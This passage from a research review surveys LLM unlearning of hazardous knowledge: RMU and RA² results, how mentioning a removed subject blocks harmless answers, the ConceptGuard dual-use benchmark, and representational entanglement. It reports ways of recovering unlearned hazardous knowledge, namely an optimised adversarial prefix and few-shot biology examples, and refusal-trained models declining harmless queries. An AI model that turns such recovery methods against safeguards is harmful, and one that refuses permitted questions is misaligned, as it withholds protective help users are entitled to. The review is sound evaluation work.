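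Hu and colleagues describe a harder case that joining two questions can't imitate. Their example is the single question "Is Botox an appropriate treatment for migraines?" Doctors do use Botox for this, but it is botulinum toxin, a potential weapon. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear how a good unlearned model should reply. If the goal is to preserve protective knowledge, it seems clearer that a patient asking about a licensed treatment should get a useful reply.

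### One strange word in a wrong answer

A smaller change to the prompt can also cause trouble. Building on a test by Thaker and colleagues, Hu and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with a term that appears often in the forget texts. For one algebra question, the options became three numbers and the name of a viral protein.

If anything, this should make the question easier, because a protein is obviously not the answer to an algebra problem. Scores barely changed for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, but RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%.

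The likely cause is RMU's enlarged activations, which a single term such as "SARS-CoV-2" can apparently trigger in the middle of a question. The model then has to choose an answer despite the disturbance. By contrast, the original Zephyr-7B gained three points from the change when Ling and colleagues ran a version of this test.

### RA² and forget-adjacent utility

Ling and colleagues call what these tests measure *forget-adjacent utility*. It is a model's average score on harmless questions after the prompt has moved towards the removed subject, as long as the question and its right answer stay the same:

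$$U_{\text{adj}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[s(f,\;T(x;c),\;y)\big],\qquad \Delta=U_{\text{plain}}-U_{\text{adj}}$$

Here *f* is the unlearned model, *x* is a harmless question and *y* is its answer. The context *c* comes from the removed subject, and *T* is the method of inserting it. The score is *s*, and the gap Δ is how much the context lowers it.

They inserted the context in three ways. The first replaces a wrong option, as before. The second puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question. The third adds only a label, such as "biosecurity risk" before a question about accounting, and compares the result with that of a harmless label.

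Their method, Retain-Anchored Attraction or RA², changes where unlearning sends the model's activations. Where RMU pushes activations on hazardous text in a random direction, RA² pulls them towards activations that ordinary text produces. For Zephyr-7B, it works like this:

1. The researchers run retain texts through the model and record its activations at the seventh layer. They choose 5,000 that are as different from each other as possible, to serve as anchors.
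2. For 100 steps they use only retain texts, and each anchor moves gradually towards the activations nearest to it. The anchors continue to adjust in this way throughout the run.
3. They feed the model a forget text. For each token, they find the three anchors whose directions are most similar to the token's activations, and give the closest one the most weight.
4. They adjust the parameters so that the token's activations point more towards those anchors.
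5. In the same step, they keep the eighth layer's activations on retain texts close to those of the original model.

In symbols, *u* is the activation for a forget token, *r<sub>j</sub>* an anchor and *N*(*u*) the set of the three nearest. The weights α<sub>j</sub> add up to 1, and *h* and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the eighth layer's activations in the changing and original models:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{-d(u,r_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in N(u)}e^{-d(u,r_i)/\tau}},\qquad d(u,r)=1-\cos(u,r)$$

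$$L=\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\sum_{j\in N(u)}\alpha_j\,d(u,r_j)\Big]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2\big]$$

The temperature τ sets how much more weight the closest anchor gets than the others. At the paper's setting of τ = 1, anchors at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 37%, 33% and 30%, so the target is close to a plain average of the three.

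The table gives average scores over ten runs. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with extra training against attacks.

| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MMLU with one option replaced | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B, original** | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |
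| **Qwen3-8B, original** | 76.2% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 31.9% | 58.6% | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| RA² | 31.0% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 50.6% |

This test has the control that BLUR lacked. Putting a WMDP question first lowered the original Zephyr-7B's score by only 2.2 points but lowered the RMU version's by 27. RMU kept 15% of the original model's above-chance score on these prompts. RA² kept 56%, which is a large improvement but still a loss of nearly half.

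Some of the improvement depends on when unlearning stops. When Ling and colleagues increased the pull towards the anchors by a third, the average score on hazardous biology and computer security fell from 30.6% to 28.1%, close to RMU's 27.6%. The score after a WMDP question fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, only three points above RMU's average. These are single runs, but they suggest that RA² loses much of its advantage on this test when it removes as much hazardous knowledge as RMU does.

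The direction of the pull seems to matter. Reversing it, so that activations moved away from the anchors, produced about as much forgetting, but the model scored only 25.9% after a WMDP question.

The results for labels are weaker. RA² scored 56.7% on questions with a hazardous label and RMU scored 50.2%, but the scores from single runs are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests there were only 64 questions. If so, the margin of error is about ±12 points. Averaging over ten runs doesn't reduce it, because each run uses the same questions.

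Ling and colleagues also did not test RA² on expert questions close to the hazardous subject, such as those in WMDP++, so it is unclear whether the model kept its knowledge of virology.

### Blocked access or lost knowledge?

The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 56.5% on plain MMLU questions and 29.5% when a WMDP question came first. The parameters were the same both times, so the model must still have had the knowledge, but the context blocked its access to it.

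In one example, Ling and colleagues asked the RMU version which pigment makes plants green, and it answered chlorophyll. When they added a note before the question saying that it came from a biosecurity review and needed no dangerous detail, the same model wrote "This is a saaaa".

People who need help may usually find their access to safety knowledge blocked, because they rarely ask for first aid without mentioning what went wrong. For example, someone might ask, "I've mixed bleach and ammonia, what should I do?"

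A low score on WMDP++ is harder to interpret, because its questions are close to the hazardous subject even without added context. Diamant and colleagues put other nearby biology questions, with their answers, before the one they wanted the model to answer. This raised the score of Zephyr-7B, unlearned with ELM, from 28% to 93%. A few hints from related questions can't explain a rise that large, so ELM had mostly blocked the knowledge rather than removed it.

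Adding the examples had the opposite effect on SimNPO. Zephyr-7B scored 67% on the questions alone and 25% with the examples in front, so harmless biology was enough to block knowledge the model had shown without them. With either model, every method except ELM scored exactly 25% after the examples. Random guesses would produce more varied scores, so these models probably gave the same letter every time, on a test where each letter is correct equally often.

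A researcher could ask about a particular fact, such as what to do when someone has swallowed drain cleaner, in several ways to separate the two explanations for it.

| Question alone | With the removed subject mentioned | Alone, after a recovery attempt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | The knowledge is intact |
| Right | Wrong | Not needed | The context blocks access |
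| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Unlearning blocked access even without the context |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The knowledge is lost, or the recovery attempt was too weak |

The recovery attempt must not teach the model the answer. Hu and colleagues briefly trained unlearned models on 20 paragraphs of *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, this raised the overlap with the original model's answers to hazardous questions from 0.12 to 0.15, and training on general college biology raised it to 0.17. They measured only hazardous knowledge, but the same training would work for a protect set. If a model can give first-aid advice again after training on the filler, it didn't learn the advice from that text.

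An attack can serve the same purpose. Diamant and colleagues used a program to find a string of text that makes an unlearned model behave internally like the original. After unlearning with OrthoGrad, Llama-3 scored 27.4% on hazardous biology. With the string in front of the prompt, it scored 62.5%, not far below the original model's 69.1%. Nobody tried the attack on harmless questions close to the removed subject.

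Such an experiment needs two controls. The first is to run the original model on the same prompts, because longer prompts can lower its scores too, as they did in the BLUR results. The second is to replace the hazardous passage in some prompts with a harmless one of the same length, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of prompt length.

A third comparison would be with a model that never learned the material. Ling and colleagues used one whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, and compared its answers on 3,000 mixed prompts with those of the unlearned models. In a plot of the answers, those from RA² were closest to those from this model and its unfiltered counterpart. The plotting method distorts distances, so the plot is only weak evidence for RA². A model like this would be more useful as a check in a recovery experiment, because if it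 also starts answering after the recovery attempt, the attempt taught it something.

Restoring access to harmless knowledge can also restore access to some hazardous knowledge. Adding a few harmless biology questions to the prompt as examples, which any user can do, raised the ELM version's score on nearby biology from 28% to 93% and its score on hazardous biology from 26.6% to 47.1%.

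## ConceptGuard: harmful and harmless uses of the same concept

The same subject can be harmful or harmless depending on what someone does with it. A person who asks about fake delivery messages may want to send one or to avoid falling for one. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether a model can lose the harmful use of a concept and keep the harmless one. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples across 68 dual-use concepts, such as encryption, fraud and chemical synthesis. WMDP++, BLUR and the RA² experiments instead use harmless questions that are close to a hazardous subject or share a prompt with one. DUSK also mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, but those facts only shared a document, while both halves of a ConceptGuard pair may depend on the same fact.

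### How GPT-5 wrote the pairs

An invented pair for the concept of fraud might have these two queries:

- *Harmful:* Write a text message that tricks people into paying a fake parcel fee.
- *Harmless:* How can I tell whether a text message about a parcel fee is fake?

Each query in the benchmark has an answer. The harmful answers make up the forget set and the harmless ones the retain set. Kale and Harris built them in four steps:

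1. GPT-5 read harmful requests and labelled each with a concept of one or two words, if the concept also had ordinary uses.
2. Two graduate students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, merged overlapping labels into broader concepts. They dropped examples they couldn't agree on and groups with only one or two members, which cut the collection from 6,732 examples to 2,583.
3. GPT-5 read each harmful request and answer, then wrote a harmless question about the same concept and an answer of 180–250 words. Its instructions were to keep the structure and style of the harmful answer.
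4. GPT-5 read every answer, harmful and harmless, and wrote a new query likely to draw out something similar. These queries are the test.

The average concept has 38 pairs, but cybersecurity has 302 and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access) has 219.

The students also checked about 1,000 of the concept labels and 387 of the harmless examples. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for the labels and 0.88 for the examples, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores show that the students applied the same standard, but they don't measure how many examples met it. Both students specialised in computing, so they could have missed an error in an answer about chemistry.

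GPT-5.4 marks the answers from 0 to 1, using one prompt to judge harmfulness and another to judge helpfulness. At first its marks agreed poorly with the students', with an average kappa of 0.44. The prompts contained sample answers, and GPT-5.4 sometimes seemed to mark an answer by how closely it resembled them. After Kale and Harris removed the samples, the average kappa on 200 new answers was 0.72.

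### The separation score

For a concept *c*, separation is the average helpfulness of the answers to its harmless queries minus the average harmfulness of the answers to its harmful ones. The overall score weights each concept by its share of the queries, *w<sub>c</sub>*:

$$\text{Sep}(c)=\text{Help}_c-\text{Harm}_c,\qquad \text{CtxtSep}=\sum_c w_c\,\text{Sep}(c)$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that answers only the harmful queries scores −1. Every concept has equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries, so the overall score is average helpfulness minus average harmfulness. Pairing each harmless query with a different harmful one would therefore not change the score.

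Subtracting one average from the other also hides which of them is the problem. Consider two invented models:

| Invented model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Model A explains well how to spot a fake parcel message but often writes one on request. Model B almost never helps fraudsters but gives poor advice to people who receive these messages. A developer needs both averages to choose between them, because one worried about misuse would prefer B and one worried about losing protective knowledge would prefer A.

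Both judges give gibberish a low score, because the harmfulness prompt instructs GPT-5.4 to score incomprehensible answers low. A model that produced only gibberish would have a separation near 0. Llama-3.1-8B had a separation of −0.06 after learning both halves of the pairs, so reducing it to gibberish would have slightly improved its score.

### RMU reaches half the reference score

Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on all the harmful and harmless answers. They then tried to remove the harmful half with SimNPO, RMU, UNDIAL, or gradient ascent plus a retaining loss. UNDIAL trains a model to copy its own earlier predictions, but with the words of the harmful answers made less likely. The four models were Llama-3.1-8B and the versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

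They also trained two reference models for the smallest Qwen and for Llama. The retain-only model was trained only on the harmless answers. The refusal-trained model was trained on the harmless answers and a short refusal for every harmful prompt.

The table gives the scores for those two base models, with separation in bold.

| Version | Qwen-2.5-3B: help | Harm | Separation | Llama-3.1-8B: help | Harm | Separation |
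|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.11 | **0.22** | 0.26 | 0.08 | **0.18** |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.52 | 0.65 | **−0.13** | 0.59 | 0.65 | **−0.06** |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.07 | **0.01** | 0.22 | 0.08 | **0.14** |
| SimNPO | 0.48 | 0.23 | **0.25** | 0.51 | 0.27 | **0.24** |
| RMU | 0.48 | 0.22 | **0.26** | 0.52 | 0.21 | **0.31** |
| UNDIAL | 0.21 | 0.19 | **0.02** | 0.48 | 0.24 | **0.24** |

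An earlier version of the paper lists some higher separation scores, including 0.38 for RMU on Llama, but these don't match the averages beside them.

On Llama, the retain-only model scored 0.62 and the refusal-trained model 0.43. RMU, the best of the four methods, scored 0.31. Kale and Harris conclude from all four base models that current methods reduce harmful answers but poorly separate harmful uses of a concept from harmless ones.

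Some of RMU's shortfall must come from lost helpfulness. Harmfulness can't go below zero, so the retain-only model, with a separation of 0.62, has a helpfulness of at least 0.62, compared with RMU's 0.52. If the retain-only model's harmfulness were 0.08, the same as the original Llama's, its helpfulness would be 0.70, and the gap would be made up of 0.18 in lost helpfulness and 0.13 in leftover harmfulness.

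Refusal training probably did worse than never showing the model the harmful examples because the model learned to refuse some harmless queries about the same concepts. By the same arithmetic, the refusal-trained model's helpfulness was at least 0.19 lower than the retain-only model's, unless it gave more harmful answers, which would be odd.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites ConceptGuard as confirming that standard methods struggle to suppress hazardous answers without degrading closely related harmless expertise. This is plainly true of gradient ascent but less clear for RMU and SimNPO, which lowered Llama's helpfulness only from 0.59 to 0.52 and 0.51, respectively.

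The original models scored surprisingly low. Llama-3.1-8B got only 0.26 for helpfulness, though it can presumably explain how to protect data on a network. One possible reason is that Kale and Harris cut answers off at 375 tokens, or about 280 words. The original model may often have exceeded that limit, while the other versions had trained on harmless answers that averaged 212 words. If so, much of the apparent gain in helpfulness from fine-tuning comes from shorter answers, and comparing unlearned models with the original is a poor way to measure how much they know. The retain-only model is a fairer baseline because it trained on the same harmless answers.

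With 2,583 queries on each side, sampling error is small, so variation between runs matters more. The paper mentions three random seeds in one place and one run per setting in another. The gap between RMU and the retain-only model is probably too large to be explained by variation between runs, but the 0.01 gap between RMU and SimNPO on Qwen could easily be. Their order reverses when every concept counts equally, with SimNPO at 0.32 and RMU at 0.30.

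### Which concepts separate badly

Kale and Harris list the three concepts on which each method scored best and the three on which it scored worst. The lists for each model draw on only eight concepts, apparently those whose scores varied most between methods, among concepts with at least 50 pairs.

On Qwen-2.5-3B, chemical synthesis and robotics were among the three worst concepts for both RMU and SimNPO, and automation was among the three best. On Llama, automation was among the three worst for both methods, while encryption and telecommunications were among the best.

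The two strongest methods often agree on which concepts separate best and worst on a given model, but those concepts change from model to model. This fits the conclusion that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. But on Qwen, anonymity was among SimNPO's best concepts and RMU's worst, and the same was true of social engineering on Llama.

Automation is the only concept in both models' lists, so it is the only one we can compare across models. The margins of error are also wide. If marks for individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.3, a concept with 50 pairs has a margin of about 0.12 either way, which is more than enough to change the order of a ranking of eight concepts.

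The result for chemical synthesis is the most worrying for someone trying to keep chemical safety knowledge in a model. But a low separation score could mean that the model lost harmless chemistry, kept harmful chemistry, or both, and the rankings don't show which.

### Unlearning what the model has just been taught

The harmfulness score on Llama rose from 0.08 in the original model to 0.65 after fine-tuning, then fell to 0.21 after RMU. The original Llama probably scored so low because its safety training made it refuse. Its training data must have included plenty about fraud, and it could presumably have written a fake parcel message without that safety training. If so, fine-tuning on thousands of harmful answers mostly removed the refusals, and unlearning mostly restored some way of not answering.

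If this is right, the benchmark measures how well a method can reverse a recent change in behaviour. Developers who want to remove hazardous biology knowledge face a different problem, because the model learned it during its original training. A method could do well on ConceptGuard and still leave that older knowledge in place.

The retain-only model has the same limitation. It never trained on the benchmark's harmful answers, but it may still have harmful knowledge from its original training or from the harmless answers, all of which it learned. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that retraining without a set of documents removes only what was observable in them, and a model can still work out similar content from what remains. The 0.62 score is therefore a useful target for separating the two kinds of answer, but a model without the harmful knowledge might score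 differently.

### Queries based on the training answers

GPT-5 wrote each test query from an answer that the model had trained on. Kale and Harris acknowledge that the queries are not held out and that the test therefore mainly measures memorisation.

The harmless answers are also the retain set, so a helpfulness score of 0.52 mainly shows that the model kept much of what RMU trained it to keep. The score could be much lower for harmless uses outside the retain set.

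A researcher could answer this by splitting the existing pairs differently. They could unlearn with the pairs for 50 concepts and test on the other 18, or hold out a fifth of the pairs in each concept. Either way, the held-out harmless items would work as a protect set.

When Kale and Harris used a smaller forget set of harmful data but kept the same mix of concepts in the retain set, separation rose slightly for every method. They attribute most of the gain to the retain set's greater influence, which raised helpfulness.

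### What the pairs leave out

The labelling instructions told GPT-5 to skip any concept where merely seeking information could be risky. This excludes the catastrophic hazards, such as biological weapons, that make developers consider unlearning. The precaution is sensible for a public dataset, but it means the results come largely from subjects like fraud and disinformation. They can't show whether a model would keep its knowledge of vaccines after losing knowledge of dangerous viruses.

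The harmless examples also cover less than the word "harmless" suggests. In one printed pair, the harmful query is a request for a script to steal user data, and the harmless one is about how to protect it. Another pairs a request for fake news with a question about how to identify it. GPT-5 had instructions to produce educational or awareness-raising answers, so many of the harmless items are probably advice on defence. That makes ConceptGuard one of the few tests in this field that include a lot of protective knowledge. It is weaker on neighbouring knowledge, such as how a parcel company sorts its deliveries.

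The pairs so often contrast attack with defence that a model might tell harmful and harmless examples apart without understanding the concept. Queries containing "steal" or "create" are usually harmful, while those containing "protect" or "identify" are usually harmless. The answers also differ in style. One harmful answer opens with "Sure, here's one", while GPT-5 wrote all the harmless answers in its own style, despite the instruction to match the style. An unlearning method could therefore learn to suppress a writing style.

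A simple check would be to train a small classifier on the queries with the concept words removed. If it can still tell harmful queries from harmless ones nearly every time, a high separation score is weak evidence that a model distinguishes between uses of the same concept.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) controls the wording more tightly, but it tests models that haven't undergone unlearning. Each of its 115 sets contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, with the same level of detail and complexity. A set counts as safe only if the model answers all three versions safely. GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely in more sets. ConceptGuard could likewise count the pairs where the model both helps with the harmless query and withholds the harmful answer.

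Uppaal and colleagues also tried five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, the models answered all five safely in 53% of sets, all five unsafely in 21%, and some safely but not others in 25%. The intent was the same across each set, so the answers depended at least partly on the wording.

### Can intent define knowledge?

Kale and Harris argue that harm comes from how people use a concept, but earlier benchmarks treat knowledge as a list of independent facts and test whether a model still recalls them. A developer who removed everything about fraud would also remove advice on avoiding it. Kale and Harris therefore want unlearning to remove unsafe applications of a concept and keep correct and useful ones. This is a reasonable description of how a good model should behave.

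The two queries about parcel messages need the same knowledge. To explain how to spot a fake, a model has to know that fakes often ask for a small fee, set a short deadline and link to an address that looks almost right. Anyone who knows those three facts can write a fake. A model with a perfect separation score would still know all three and would have lost only a way of using them, so the term "unlearning" overstates the change.

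The wording of a query doesn't reliably show the user's intent. A company's security trainer might ask for a fake parcel message to test staff, and a fraudster might ask how people recognise fakes to improve his own. Going by wording, the trainer's query belongs in ConceptGuard's harmful half and the fraudster's in the harmless half.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Whether answering is safe depends on who is asking and why. Wybitul classes unlearning as non-contextual because it removes a concept for everyone. A safety-trained model can take into account what users say about themselves, but users can lie. Attackers can also split a harmful request into several ordinary questions, and a model that judges each question by its apparent intent would answer them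 all. Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials instead, so that the model does not have to judge intent.

Barez and colleagues likewise count knowledge whose safety depends on context among the hardest to remove. A developer can find a training document and try to undo its effect, but can't tell from the training data what a future user will want the knowledge for. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* adds that unlearning controls only the model, and that people can use innocuous answers for harm in more ways than anyone could anticipate.

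Sorting by intent therefore works for choosing a protect set only when the harmful use needs information that the harmless use doesn't. For example, a model can lose detailed instructions for making a drug and still explain what the drug does to the heart. The harmful use of the bleach warning needs nothing beyond the warning itself, so sorting by intent would put it in both the forget set and the retain set.

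Another option is to judge the answer and ignore the reason for asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this kind of training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including partial answers and safer alternatives. A model trained this way could list the signs of a fake parcel message for anyone who asked, while always refusing to write a finished one. It would also judge the bleach warning the same way regardless of who asked.

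It is also hard to judge whether an answer is safe. Uppaal and colleagues sorted answers to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave. Direct answers were unsafe 52% of the time, and answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe 19% of the time. Leaving out details was therefore a poor safeguard by itself, and a developer who keeps only vague versions of hazardous facts could lose useful detail without gaining much safety.

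## Why neighbouring knowledge is lost: shared representations

Unlearning can damage even the facts that developers have chosen to keep. The usual explanation is that a model stores related subjects partly in the same places. Virology and vaccine science both involve antibodies, cells and the surfaces of viruses, so training adjusts many of the same parameters for both, and texts on the two subjects produce similar activations. An update that changes how the model handles one subject therefore also changes how it handles the other. Researchers call this overlap entanglement.

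In the parameters, the overlap shows up in the gradients. The gradient of a text's loss is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple η of the forget text's gradient, *g<sub>f</sub>*, to the parameters. The loss on a text the developer wants to keep, whose gradient is *g<sub>k</sub>*, then changes by about

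$$\Delta L_{\text{keep}}\approx \eta\,\langle g_f,\,g_k\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the model gets worse at the text it should keep, and if it is zero, a small step does almost no harm.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses this approximation to identify which forget texts cause the damage. When a forget set included information the model had never memorised, that information caused most of the loss on the retain set, although there was nothing in it to remove. The gradients of facts the model had memorised overlapped much less with those of the retain set. So a developer who puts a whole library of papers in the forget set may be damaging retained knowledge by including papers the model never learned.

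### A two-dimensional example

Activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Let *h* = (1, 0) be the direction a model uses for a hazardous fact about a virus. Let *v* = (cos θ, sin θ) stand for a harmless fact about a vaccine, at an angle θ to the first. Removing the hazardous direction means subtracting the part of *v* that lies along it:

$$v'=v-\langle v,h\rangle\,h=(0,\ \sin\theta)$$

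At 60°, the harmless vector starts as (0.50, 0.87) and ends as (0, 0.87), so 87% of its length survives.

| Angle between the two | Harmless vector before | After removal | Length left | Squared length lost (cos² θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 100% | 0% |
| 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | 87% | 25% |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | 71% | 50% |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | (0, 0.50) | 50% | 75% |
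| 10° | (0.98, 0.17) | (0, 0.17) | 17% | 97% |
| 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% | 100% |

The bottom row is the case of the bleach warning, where the harmless fact contains the hazardous one.

A whole subject takes up more than one direction. If the vector (0.50, 0.50, 0.71) represents some harmless knowledge, removing the first direction leaves 87% of its length, and removing the second as well leaves 71%. A broad forget set probably covers more directions than a narrow one, and so removes more of the neighbouring knowledge.

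The last column of the table matches a theorem in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), which compares gradient ascent on one deleted point in linear regression with retraining without that point. To a close approximation, the extra error on a kept point is proportional to the square of its inner product with the deleted one. For vectors of length 1, that square is cos² θ, where θ is the angle between them, so a kept point at 30° has three times as much extra error as one at 60°.

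They also show why a retain set is only a partial remedy. In a related model, which unlearns by training on random labels, further training on the whole retain set restores the right behaviour on the retain points, but the model can still be wrong on other points that lie partly along the removed directions. This is a mathematical reason to keep a protect set out of training, since results on the retain set may not show this damage.

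The same thing happens in real networks. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch pictures from an image classifier's training data. After gradient ascent, the classifier got 69.6% of all test pictures right, compared with 72.1% for one retrained without the deleted pictures. But it got 66.6% of the remaining couch pictures right, compared with 99.7% for the retrained classifier.

Among the facts a language model was meant to keep, *GONE* (2026) compared those most similar to the forgotten facts with those least similar. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the two groups. Overlap may also explain why a model can fail a harmless question only when the prompt mentions the removed subject. Ling and colleagues suggest that the mention activates features that unlearning has displaced.

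### The entanglement score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, put a number on the overlap, in experiments with image classifiers. Their entanglement score compares how spread out the forget and retain sets are with how far apart they are:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_r\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

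Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the network's activations for picture *i*, just before the layer that chooses a class. The mean activations for the retain set, the forget set and all the pictures are μ<sub>r</sub>, μ<sub>f</sub> and μ. The numerator adds up how widely each set scatters around its own mean, and the denominator measures how far the two means lie from the overall mean. If each set has a scatter of 4 and each mean is 1 unit from the overall mean, the score is 8. If the means move out to 2 units, the score falls to 2.

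The score can mislead because it depends only on means and scatter. If the forget set formed two tight clusters on opposite sides of the retain set, its mean would fall in the middle and the score would be very high, even though a network could easily separate the forget set from the retain set.

Zhao and colleagues created forget sets with different entanglement scores by training a network on all the pictures and sorting the pictures by distance from the overall mean. The 3,000 farthest pictures became the low-entanglement set, and they took the medium and high sets from further down the list. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

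They rated each method by how closely its accuracy matched that of a network retrained without the forget set. The rating multiplies the agreement on the forget, retain and test pictures, and 1 is a perfect match. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning at all | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
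| Gradient ascent with a retaining loss | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Random labels for the forget set | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Every method did worse on the high-entanglement set, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that entanglement makes unlearning harder. The first row casts doubt on this, because the network there had unlearned nothing and so can't have suffered collateral loss, yet its rating also fell by 0.18. The likely cause is memorisation. The network depended more on having seen the pictures in the high set, which had an average memorisation score of 0.39, compared with 0.08 in the low set. Of the seven unlearning methods tested on CIFAR-10, only random labelling showed a clearly larger fall than the network that had unlearned nothing.

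Entanglement and memorisation may well be distinct, as Zhao and colleagues argue. But their way of choosing forget sets changed both at once, so their results can't show how much each contributed to the difficulty.

### Changing the model instead of the data

A cleaner test keeps the data and the unlearning method the same and changes only the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt ran such a test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026). They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology separated from everything else to different degrees.

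To separate it, they borrowed a training technique called Selective Gradient Masking. In each of the model's 16 layers they reserved a small group of parameters for biology: one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 other internal units. Training then treated articles in three ways:

1. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, updated only the reserved parameters.
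2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters were off, so the model had to learn to do without them.
3. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

The first model was trained without this procedure, which was applied to the others for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. Biology moved away from the other subjects as this share rose, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. A version of Zhao and colleagues' score and two other measures all showed this pattern.

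Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to make every model unlearn biology. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on words the model predicts confidently, and also trains on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their starting values. The third method was RMU. None of the methods used information about how the models had been trained.

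They tried four to six settings per method, each with five random seeds, and compared the models at the same mild degree of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. The retain set left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the subjects closest to biology, so that they could be used to test neighbouring knowledge.

| Method | Damage to distant subjects in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
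|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times, with overlapping margins of error | Same order of models, with overlapping margins |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

RMU did so little damage that a factor of four is a tiny difference in loss. One of the less separated models also did about as well as the most separated ones. The result for weighted gradient ascent is the strongest and matters most for protective knowledge, because the neighbouring articles included medicine and health. Advice on what to do after a poisoning would be in that group, and no method was trained to protect it.

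Because the forget set was the same for all six models, the differences between them can't come from some articles being easier to forget than others, as they could in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. They also can't come from a change of algorithm. This experiment is therefore the best evidence so far that entanglement itself causes some of the damage.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. A rival explanation is that the procedure collects biology knowledge in a small group of parameters, and knowledge stored in one place might be easier to remove even if its activations still overlapped with those of other subjects. The six models also fall into two clusters, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups than to a smooth curve.

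Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tried something similar on an already trained 3-billion-parameter Llama that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They first trained it to move its activations on the forget texts away from those on the retain texts, with no forgetting loss, and then ran an ordinary unlearning method. Compared with the same total amount of ordinary unlearning, this raised their overall score, which combines forgetting with remaining usefulness, from 0.734 to 0.771 for SimNPO and from 0.654 to 0.704 for NPO.

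The first stage had already made the forget texts much harder to extract, though, lowering one measure from 0.890 to 0.434. Some of the gain may therefore come from this earlier forgetting.

### When connections help a fact survive

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied how entanglement affects the knowledge a developer wants to remove, whereas the studies so far cover knowledge the developer wants to keep. They made four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters unlearn the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators, then checked which facts the models could still recall.

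Their measure of entanglement comes from the source texts instead of the model's activations. They drew a graph that links people, places and events mentioned together, and picked out the most prominent ones as anchors. A prompt's score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

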